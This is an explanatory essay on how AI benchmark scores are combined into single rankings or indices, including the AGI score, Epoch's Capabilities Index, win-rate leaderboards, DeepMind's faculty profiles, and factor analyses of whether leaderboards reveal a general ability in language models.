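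The evidence for a real change at Anthropic is fairly good, but "twice as fast" holds only in the units of its index. A stronger test would fix the date of the suspected bend in advance, run old and new models on the same tasks with the same harness and budget, and check whether the bend appears whether scores are expressed as percentages, log-odds or hours. This requires access to the old models. When METR changed versions in January, it could re-estimate only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy and run it years later.

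## Combining many scores into one number

Even with a clean and precise score for every model on every benchmark, an evaluator who wants a single number has to decide which benchmarks to include, how to put their scores on a common scale, how much weight to give each one, and what kind of average to take. Any of these decisions can change which model ranks first. The table shows two invented models.

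| | Programming | Mathematics | Law | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 30 | **70.0** | 62.4 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 68 | 69.3 | **69.3** |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, while the geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. An evaluator who uses the arithmetic mean assumes that a point gained in one field makes up for a point lost in another. Strength in one field makes up for much less under the geometric mean, which depends on the ratios between scores rather than the differences in points. A's scores are about 1.3 times B's in two fields, but B's law score is nearly 2.3 times A's, so B has the higher geometric mean. A zero in any field makes the geometric mean zero.

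The order can change even if the evaluator sticks to the arithmetic mean. A second programming test with the same scores would widen A's lead from 0.7 to 5.5 points, while a second law test would put B nine points ahead. Rescaling the scores can also change the order. If the law test is multiple-choice with four options, a model that guesses will get about 25%, so an evaluator might rescale its scores to make 25% count as zero. A's law score then becomes 6.7 and B's 57.3, and B leads on average by 65.8 to 62.2.

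A benchmark with widely spread scores also influences an average more than one with scores close together, whatever its official weight. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, demonstrate this by adding noise to the answer key. If an evaluator replaces the answers to half of the programming items with random ones, every model's score moves halfway toward the guessing level. The models stay in the same order on that test, but A's lead shrinks from 20 points to 10, and B wins overall.

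### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, proposes a single score for how close an AI system is to AGI. It divides ability into ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that matches a well-educated adult in all of them scores 100%.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
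| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Some later work gives GPT-5 58%, but the ten domain scores add up to 57%.

Each domain's ten points come from smaller tests. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. Speed consists of ten one-point tests, so moving a mouse pointer quickly counts as much toward AGI as planning. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't provide a fixed set of questions. They describe the tasks, give examples and leave the grading to people, who may reach different totals. This makes the test harder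 to train for, but also harder to repeat exactly.

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5's distance from 100% depends much more on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other domains' weights shrank equally to make room, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 51%. The table is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can do more than GPT-4, but weak evidence that it is 57% of the way to artificial general intelligence.

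Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the domains equally. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still earns nine points for speed, and he doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and his co-authors largely agree. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the domain scores along with the total.

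The published scores are also out of date. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses figures from the 2025 table, although OpenAI has released several newer models since then. A new grading would probably give a higher total, because GPT-5 got no points for adaptation (inferring unstated rules from feedback), and the leading models have since mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require something similar.

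### Making a zero count for more

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an arithmetic mean is the wrong way to combine these domains, because a weak component can limit a whole system. He replaces it with a family of averages:

*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

where each *s* is a domain score and *p* sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, as *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Rather than choose one value, Fourati averages *M*ₚ over the range from −1 to 1:

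*coherence score* = ½ ∫₋₁¹ *M*ₚ d*p*

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's coherence score depends mostly on its single zero, for memory storage. Fourati tried raising that zero alone to 30%. Calculated from the published domain scores, this change raises the arithmetic mean by three points, to 60%, but more than doubles the coherence score, to about 54%. A developer who read only the coherence score could mistake an improvement in one domain for a general improvement.

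The 16% in the middle of the table depends partly on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, but his calculation replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. If he had used a thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 31%, while the coherence score would have risen by only about five points.

The result also depends on how tests are grouped into domains. GPT-5 gets 70% in on-the-spot reasoning when its points are added up. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the tests within that domain, the score falls to 19% because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation. An evaluator who treats every small test as essential can bring almost any system's score close to zero.

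Fourati supports his measure by noting that the 24% it gives GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one set of puzzles depends on how hard the puzzles are and needn't match a score for general ability.

### The case for the simple average

The right average depends on how the tasks relate to one another. Suppose the scores of models A and B are success rates, and a firm has equal numbers of separate programming, mathematics and law tasks. A will complete 70.0% of them and B 69.3%, so the firm needs the arithmetic mean. If its tasks came in other proportions, it could weight the scores accordingly.

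Now suppose that every job has a programming stage, a mathematical stage and a legal stage, and fails if any stage fails. If the stages succeed or fail independently, A completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 24.3% of the jobs and B completes 33.3%. Ranking models by this product gives the same order as ranking them by their geometric mean. Fourati's view of intelligence as a chain of essential parts therefore suits jobs like these, but many office tasks don't depend on one another.

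The simple mean also rises when models improve in some domains but still have a serious weakness in another. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models gained some ability to process images and sound, and GPT-5 earned most of the points for reasoning. A measure that counts only the weakest domain gives both models zero, so it shows no progress. Anyone can recompute a simple mean and see which domain changed it, without choosing a value for *p* or a substitute for zero.

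Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another in practice. A model without long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier work, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they create an illusion of generality, partly because rereading takes a lot of computation when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. This is a good reason to test long tasks directly, but not to deny a system credit for short tasks it completes with these workarounds.

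### One scale from different exams

A simple average requires every model to have taken every benchmark. If one model has taken mostly easy tests and another mostly hard ones, their averages are not comparable. In practice, most combinations of model and benchmark have no score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

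Examiners have the same problem when students sit different papers, and they solve it with item response theory. They use students with results on several papers to work out how hard each paper is, then adjust everyone's results for difficulty. Epoch AI applies the method to models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with this formula:

*expected score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the slope, or how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, and reports a 90% interval for each model's index. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

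Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

If one model has only a WeirdML score of 59% and another has only an ARC-AGI score of 25%, reading the table backwards gives them indices of 150 and 140. This puts them on one scale even though they have no test in common. A single score is too little to rely on, so Epoch AI's published index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

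The formula assumes that capability has one dimension, so a model with a higher *C* than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Models A and B from the start of this section break that rule. Whichever model got the higher index, the formula would treat the tests it lost as noise. Comparing people with models raises the same problem. Most adults find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and can only guess at postgraduate science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

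Ho and colleagues concede that the assumption is false but defend it as a useful simplification. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Its capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. But the errors have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the reverse. Factor analysis, which looks for the dimensions behind a table of scores, can measure how much one number leaves out.

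Fitting a formula doesn't remove the earlier choices either. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low scores, and that developers can inflate the index by optimizing for popular benchmarks. Some scores come from developers, who may choose which results to publish, so Epoch adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. It also publishes separate indices for fields such as mathematics, which give a buyer some idea of how uneven a model is, while the overall index alone gives none. For example, a model might have an index of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

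### Rankings built from rankings

Some leaderboards avoid the problem of scale by counting only which model scores higher on each benchmark, not by how much. A model's mean win rate is the share of comparisons it wins across all rivals and benchmarks. By this rule, A beats B two tests to one, and B's 38-point lead in law counts the same as each of A's 20-point leads.

Ranking models by wins makes a leaderboard harder to rig than ranking them by average score. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to first place. On a leaderboard of 22 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, the typical model would need 16 subjects if the leaderboard used averages and between 44 and 45 if it used win rates. A very large gain on a few tests can raise a model's average substantially, but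 training on one test can win at most one extra comparison with each rival.

The weakness of win rates is that they depend on which other models are in the table. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting in 1950 that explains why this is hard to avoid. Zhang and Hardt apply it by treating benchmarks as voters and models as candidates. If there are at least three models, and a rule has to produce a consistent ranking from every possible combination of benchmark rankings, it can't meet all of these demands:

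- If every benchmark puts one model above another, the overall ranking does so too.
- No single benchmark dictates the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two, and not on which other models take part.

The mean win rate breaks the last of these rules. Zhang and Hardt's example compares three models, here called P, Q and R, on nine tests, then adds a fourth, S.

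| Number of tests | Order, best first | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S joins, P and Q tie with ten wins each. Q then beats S on all nine tests and P beats S on only six, so Q leads by 19 wins to 16, although nothing about P or Q has changed.

Adding a model to a combined ranking can reverse the order of two models already in it. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on MMLU's world history questions by combining accuracy, speed and length of output. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the table, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. They found reversals of this kind in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

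An evaluator can avoid such reversals by comparing two models at a time and preferring the one that does better on most measures, but the results can form a cycle, so that no ranking is consistent with all of them. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but actual results are more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues found that majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of the cases they examined. The ranking was always consistent when all three measures were versions of accuracy, and 81% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. When the comparisons form a circle, they suggest publishing a shortlist of models that each beat every model outside it, then choosing from the shortlist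 by whatever matters most to the user.

Disagreement between tests makes rankings unstable more generally. Zhang and Hardt measured how much a leaderboard's tests disagree about the order of models, which they call diversity, on seven leaderboards that use averages and eleven that use win rates. They then looked for the irrelevant changes that would disturb each ranking most. They added noise to the answer keys of the leaderboards that use averages. On those that use win rates, they added lower-ranked models and checked how the order of the top fifth changed.

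Rankings tend to be less stable when a leaderboard combines more diverse tests. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 for leaderboards that use averages and 0.61 for those that use win rates. On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13 out of 1, noise could reverse the order of 12% of all pairs of models. It could reverse 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense and has a diversity of 0.82. These are worst cases, found by deliberate search, and ordinary changes to a leaderboard would change the ranking less.

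Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only when some tests rank them differently. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no weighting could put it below GPT-4. Evidence of generality has to come from very different kinds of test, which are the most likely to rank models differently. A developer that claims its model ranks first for generality should therefore show that it still does under other reasonable weights.

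### Publishing the profile

An evaluator can also decline to combine the scores and publish them side by side. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for doing this. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The evaluator then proceeds in three stages:

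1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms.

Percentiles partly solve the problem of scale, because harder tasks lower people's scores along with the system's. The evaluator still has to choose weights and a type of average to combine scores from several tasks into one score for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't specify how to do this, but they ask for a measure of uncertainty around every estimate.

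They describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but most people would still fail. So a system could fall short of this standard and still be as general as a typical adult.

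The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, because many of the tests didn't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To fill them, Burnell and Kelly announced a contest in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries closed on 16 April, and the organizers planned to announce the results on 1 June. Entrants could try their tests on current models, but the profiles DeepMind proposes also need results from a representative sample of people.

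### Decisions that need one number

A profile of scores on ten faculties rarely shows which of two systems is better overall. If each system is equally likely to lead in any faculty, independently of the other faculties, the chance that one of them leads in all ten is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%. A firm that can buy only one system still has to weigh the faculties against each other, and without a stated formula, nobody can check whether it treated both suppliers alike.

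Ten separate trend lines also make it hard to tell whether progress has sped up, since some may bend upward while others stay flat. METR needed a combined index to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic used a version of the ECI to track capability trends when it assessed the risks of Claude Mythos Preview. A regulator whose rules apply only to models above a certain capability level also needs a cut-off that companies can calculate in advance.

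An average score is the wrong measure for some risks. A model that is excellent at breaking into computer systems is dangerous even if it is poor at everything else, and averaging in its weaker scores would hide that danger. A regulator concerned about hacking should look at that ability separately, and Epoch publishes a cyber index that measures it.

A buyer who wants a single ranking can set a minimum score for each field and average the scores of only the systems that pass, so that strengths don't hide a disabling weakness. If the minimum is 50, model A fails on law and B wins. Lowering it to 25 lets both pass, and A wins by 0.7 points, which sampling error could explain. The buyer should fix the minimums and weights before seeing the scores, and developers should publish every score in the matrix so that a law firm and a software company can each apply their own minimums and weights.

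## What a single ranking of models shows about generality

Readers of a leaderboard often conclude that the model at the top is the most general one. The argument for this comes from research on human intelligence:

1. Scores on many different tests rise and fall together across models.
2. The best explanation is one shared ability that all the tests draw on.
3. A model that ranks high must have a lot of this ability, so it is general.

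The evidence is good for the first claim and mixed for the second. But the conclusion wouldn't follow even if both were true, because a pattern across a group of models doesn't show how many kinds of task any one of them can do.

### From correlations to a general factor

Suppose five invented models take three tests.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
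| W | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| X | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Y | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Z | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The correlation between two tests measures how closely their scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

where *x* and *y* are a model's scores on the two tests, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the average scores on those tests. For programming and mathematics the result is 700/1,000, or 0.7, and the other two pairs of tests give the same figure. A set of tests has a positive manifold when every pair correlates positively.

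The first component is the weighted sum of scores that separates the models most, once the evaluator has put all the tests on the same scale. Here the three tests get equal weights, so the first component ranks the models in the same order as their averages. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

*share* = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

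The share in the table is 80%. Three unrelated tests would still give 33%, and four would give 25%, so the percentage means little unless the number of tests is also given.

A general factor is a similar quantity, but it accounts only for the variation that the tests share and excludes what is specific to each test, including noise. A single factor that correlates at √0.7, or about 0.84, with each test would reproduce all three correlations in the table. It would account for 70% of the total variation and all of the shared variation. The same table can therefore yield 80%, 70% or 100%, so percentages from different studies are often not comparable.

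The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence as the cause. Later researchers have confirmed the pattern many times. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) give an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between people's scores on different tests, and a general factor that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

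Godfrey Thomson offered a rival explanation in 1916. Suppose each test draws at random on 70 of 100 small, unrelated skills. Two tests will then share about 49 skills, and their correlation will be about 49/70, or 0.7. This matches the correlation in the table without any general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) lists Thomson's theory with others that accept the general factor as a summary of test results but deny that it is a cause. One of these, mutualism, holds that separate abilities help each other develop.

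Language models' scores on different benchmarks may also correlate because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Similarly, children's shoe sizes in a primary school correlate with their reading scores because older children have bigger feet and read better. Models also learn from much of the same text, and developers train them with popular benchmarks in mind. Krakauer points out that both could produce correlations that don't arise in human testing.

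### Two cases where the argument fails

Four models could score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on each of three tests, and all score 0 on a fourth. The first three tests would correlate perfectly. The fourth test's correlation with the others would be undefined because its scores don't vary, so an analyst would have to leave it out. The first component would then account for 100% of the variation in the remaining scores. The top model would rank highest on a perfect general factor, yet fail the fourth test completely.

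On the AGI score that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so an analysis of differences between the two would not show that both lack this ability. Tests that no model can do also tend to disappear before any such analysis, because test designers usually drop items that everyone fails or everyone passes, which don't help to tell test-takers apart.

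An analysis can also leave out whole abilities for practical reasons. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests covers spatial ability. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) leaves its only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it.

The second case has the opposite problem. These four models are all excellent at everything the evaluator tests, and they differ only by chance.

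| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Second | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| Third | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| Fourth | 94 | 94 | 96 |

Every correlation in this table is zero. The first component accounts for 33% of the variation, which is what three unrelated tests would give. There is therefore no general factor, even though each model is good at all three subjects. If the evaluator adds a fifth model that scores 20 on every test, the first component's share rises to more than 99.9%, although the original four models haven't changed.

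The strength of a general factor depends on which models are in the table. Adding some very weak models strengthens it and restricting the table to models of similar quality weakens it, though neither change affects how general any of the models is.

### Measuring generality in one system

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, set out to measure the generality of a single system without comparing it with others. They start with two imaginary systems that both get 62.5% on the same 24 items. The first scores something on each of six tasks, while the second fails two of them completely. The first looks more general if we judge by how evenly each system scores across tasks. But the second fails mostly on hard items, while the first fails every item in one subject, including the easy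 ones.

They conclude, as Dhar and colleagues later did, that a fully general system is one that can do every task up to some level of difficulty. They plot a system's success rate *ψ*(*h*) at each difficulty *h* and calculate

Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

*M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), and generality Γ = 1/*S*

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. The spread, *S*, measures how far the system's successes depart from a clean cut-off between tasks it can do and tasks it can't. The tasks for the three systems below range in difficulty from 0 to 10.

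| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves only the tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three would tie on a leaderboard that used equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty. The measure also avoids the fault in Dhar and colleagues' version, which gives more capable systems lower scores. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and another that solves everything up to difficulty 4 both have a spread of zero. An evaluator still has to report capability as well, because two systems with the same generality can behave very differently, as *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes about an earlier form of the measure.

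If two systems are both fully general in this sense, the more capable one can do everything the other can. In practice, a higher-ranked model often fails at some tasks that a lower-ranked one can do, though many people assume otherwise when they read a ranking. In the insurer's comparison of two models on 500 claims, the lower-scoring model correctly decided 25 claims that the higher-scoring model got wrong.

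Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 496 people on 23 mazes of varying difficulty. No factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variation in the results, so there was no dominant general factor. Yet some people were very general by the new measure, reliably solving mazes up to a certain difficulty. A group can therefore contain general individuals without showing a general factor.

A system can also be highly capable without being very general. In a test that involved continuing sequences of letters, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 people who took the test. The programs solved some difficult sequences of the kind they were built for but failed easy ones that followed other patterns.

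The main practical obstacle is measuring difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that identify species of iris, changing the difficulty measure changed which program ranked as the most general. For AGI, someone would have to decide whether a given contract is harder than a given proof. One possible common scale is the time a task takes people, but METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is so shallow that task length is a poor predictor of whether that model can do a task.

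### What factor analyses of leaderboards find

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in 591 language models, using scores published by March 2024. All 66 correlations between their 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than those usually found in people.

The choice of tests explains part of the difference. Nine of the 12 tests come from a single exam, MMLU. Many are much longer than a person could sit through, which reduces random error and raises the correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. Ilić and Gignac also removed some items that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, which makes scores more consistent. Even so, a single factor fitted the results poorly, and they had to add a second for knowledge and reading.

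They decided against calling their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because they had no spatial tests. They also leave open whether the models show intelligence or only "achievement". Gignac and a colleague had earlier defined intelligence in AI by performance on novel tasks, much as Chollet does, so high scores on familiar material could reflect only achievement.

Correlations between benchmark scores can't show whether high-scoring models are better at learning new tasks or were trained well on the kinds of tasks tested. Pupils at a very good school might do better than others in history, chemistry and French because they were taught all three well. Marks in the three subjects would then be positively correlated across all the pupils, a pattern called a positive manifold, whether or not those at the good school were quicker to learn a new subject.

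Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu's summary, a single factor explained 72% of the shared variation in Kearns's data and tracked the number of parameters. Kearns then fitted a curve relating size to score on each test and measured how far each model was above or below it. Using these differences in place of the scores lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the figure for people.

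Larger models might rank higher because they have more of one shared ability, or because size improves many separate abilities at once. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect test scores, with some error. This model has no dominant factor, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than an alternative based on scaling laws.

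Developers of the leading models rarely publish model sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. He took scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks he chose. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and a curve based on release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor.

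Much of the gap between the top and bottom of that leaderboard therefore comes from how recent the models are. Newer models may well be better, so this isn't an error in the ranking, but it means that comparing models released a year apart reveals little about how two models released in the same month differ.

Zhu also removed the effect of release date from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop, so the data can't show whether removing the effect of release date weakens the general factor a lot or hardly at all. Before seeing the data, Zhu had set a drop of 15 points as the threshold for success, so he reported the result as a failure.

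Four of the 12 benchmarks, including GDPval, represent paid work or the use of tools. Zhu used parallel analysis to test whether they form a factor of their own. This method keeps a factor only if it is stronger than those found in random data of the same size. Only the general factor passed. The work benchmarks did group together when he extracted three factors, but parallel analysis didn't support extracting that many.

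### Whether the general factor is fading

Krakauer claims that the general factor in AI has risen and fallen. He collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and analysed four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
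| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes this to developers initially training larger models in much the same way and later specializing, for example in reasoning or the use of tools. But four models are far too few to measure a general factor on four tests. If the models' scores on the four tests were unrelated, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variation on average, by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the last result statistically and calls the apparent second factor a descriptive observation.

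The earlier drop is better supported, though it is still based on fifteen models. Krakauer also finds it after adding a fifth benchmark, with the first component falling from 92% to 77%. He argues that release dates can't explain the drop, since each group spans at most about a year.

Rising scores might explain the weaker correlations. The models' average on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and differences between models shrink as scores approach the maximum. Correlations can then weaken because the models have all become good, as with the four models that all score about 95%, and not because they have specialized. When Krakauer instead pools the models from all periods, the first component explains 93% of the variance on the original four benchmarks, and still explains 81% after he removes the trend over time.

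Krakauer also looks for specialization by subtracting the first component and checking how the remaining scores correlate. On five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations become negative, and he infers that gains in one ability trade off against another. Most of this pattern comes from the subtraction itself. Because the first component weights the benchmarks nearly equally, subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average, so scores above that average on some tests must be balanced by scores below it on others. With five tests, the remaining correlations will average about −1/4 even if no abilities trade off, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

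After the general factor is subtracted, scores in difficult mathematics still correlate positively with scores in postgraduate science, as do scores in school arithmetic with those in programming. This suggests two groups of related abilities besides the general factor, but the evidence comes from only 19 models.

### Thousands of models, many of them related

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger sample: more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which lists models that anyone can download. It used results on individual items from six benchmarks to compare six possible structures for the models' abilities, such as a single ability or a separate ability for each benchmark.

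Hardy and colleagues preferred a structure with one general factor plus a further factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters. Most of the benchmark-specific factors had little reliable relation to size once the researchers allowed for how developers had tuned the models and who had submitted them. A larger model's better score on a reasoning benchmark may therefore come mostly from being better at tests in general.

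The 4,000 entries provide fewer than 4,000 independent pieces of evidence, because many are fine-tuned versions, mixtures or compressed copies of the same few base models. Hardy and colleagues try to correct for this by modelling differences between contributors. Ilić and Gignac had instead reduced 3,862 entries to 591, partly by comparing the models' names, and found similar results with larger samples.

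Benchmark labels were also a poor guide to which items belong together. Some structures still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random. Scores on some pairs of items still rose and fell together after the researchers had accounted for all the factors, and whatever links those items is unrelated to the ability that either benchmark is named after.

These studies support the claim that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, at least on the kinds of test that developers publish. They don't show that a single shared ability causes this. Model size, release date, common training data and overlapping skills could each produce much of this pattern, and several of them probably contribute.

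### What rankings predict well

A single index can still be a good predictor. Zhu hid the scores on each work benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation between models, compared with 46% for predictions based only on release date and size.

Using three factors raised the figure to 81% with linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With methods based on decision trees, which sort models by a series of yes-or-no questions, the average did better than the factors. The linear methods were more accurate overall, so Zhu concludes that the benchmarks contain some useful information that a single number doesn't capture. But the gain over the simple average is small.

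The test was also fairly easy, because the 11 benchmarks included the other three work benchmarks. Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test, which he didn't run. The result covers only benchmark scores, and a model's performance for an employer may be harder to predict.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) offer another defence of rankings. Leaderboards often rank models differently, even when they are meant to test the same skill. The paper suggests that this happens because some models have had more training on the kind of task being tested, rather than because models have very different abilities. Such training differs from leakage, because a model can train on multiple-choice science questions without ever seeing the ones on the test. They propose giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it.

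Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this for 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same training examples and then gave it the test. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau:

*τ* = (*pairs in the same order* − *pairs in the opposite order*) / *all pairs*

The average tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the first component's share rose from 70% to 86%.

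Fine-tuning may have created this agreement instead of revealing it. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had been released. For base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so some of the agreement was already present. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51.

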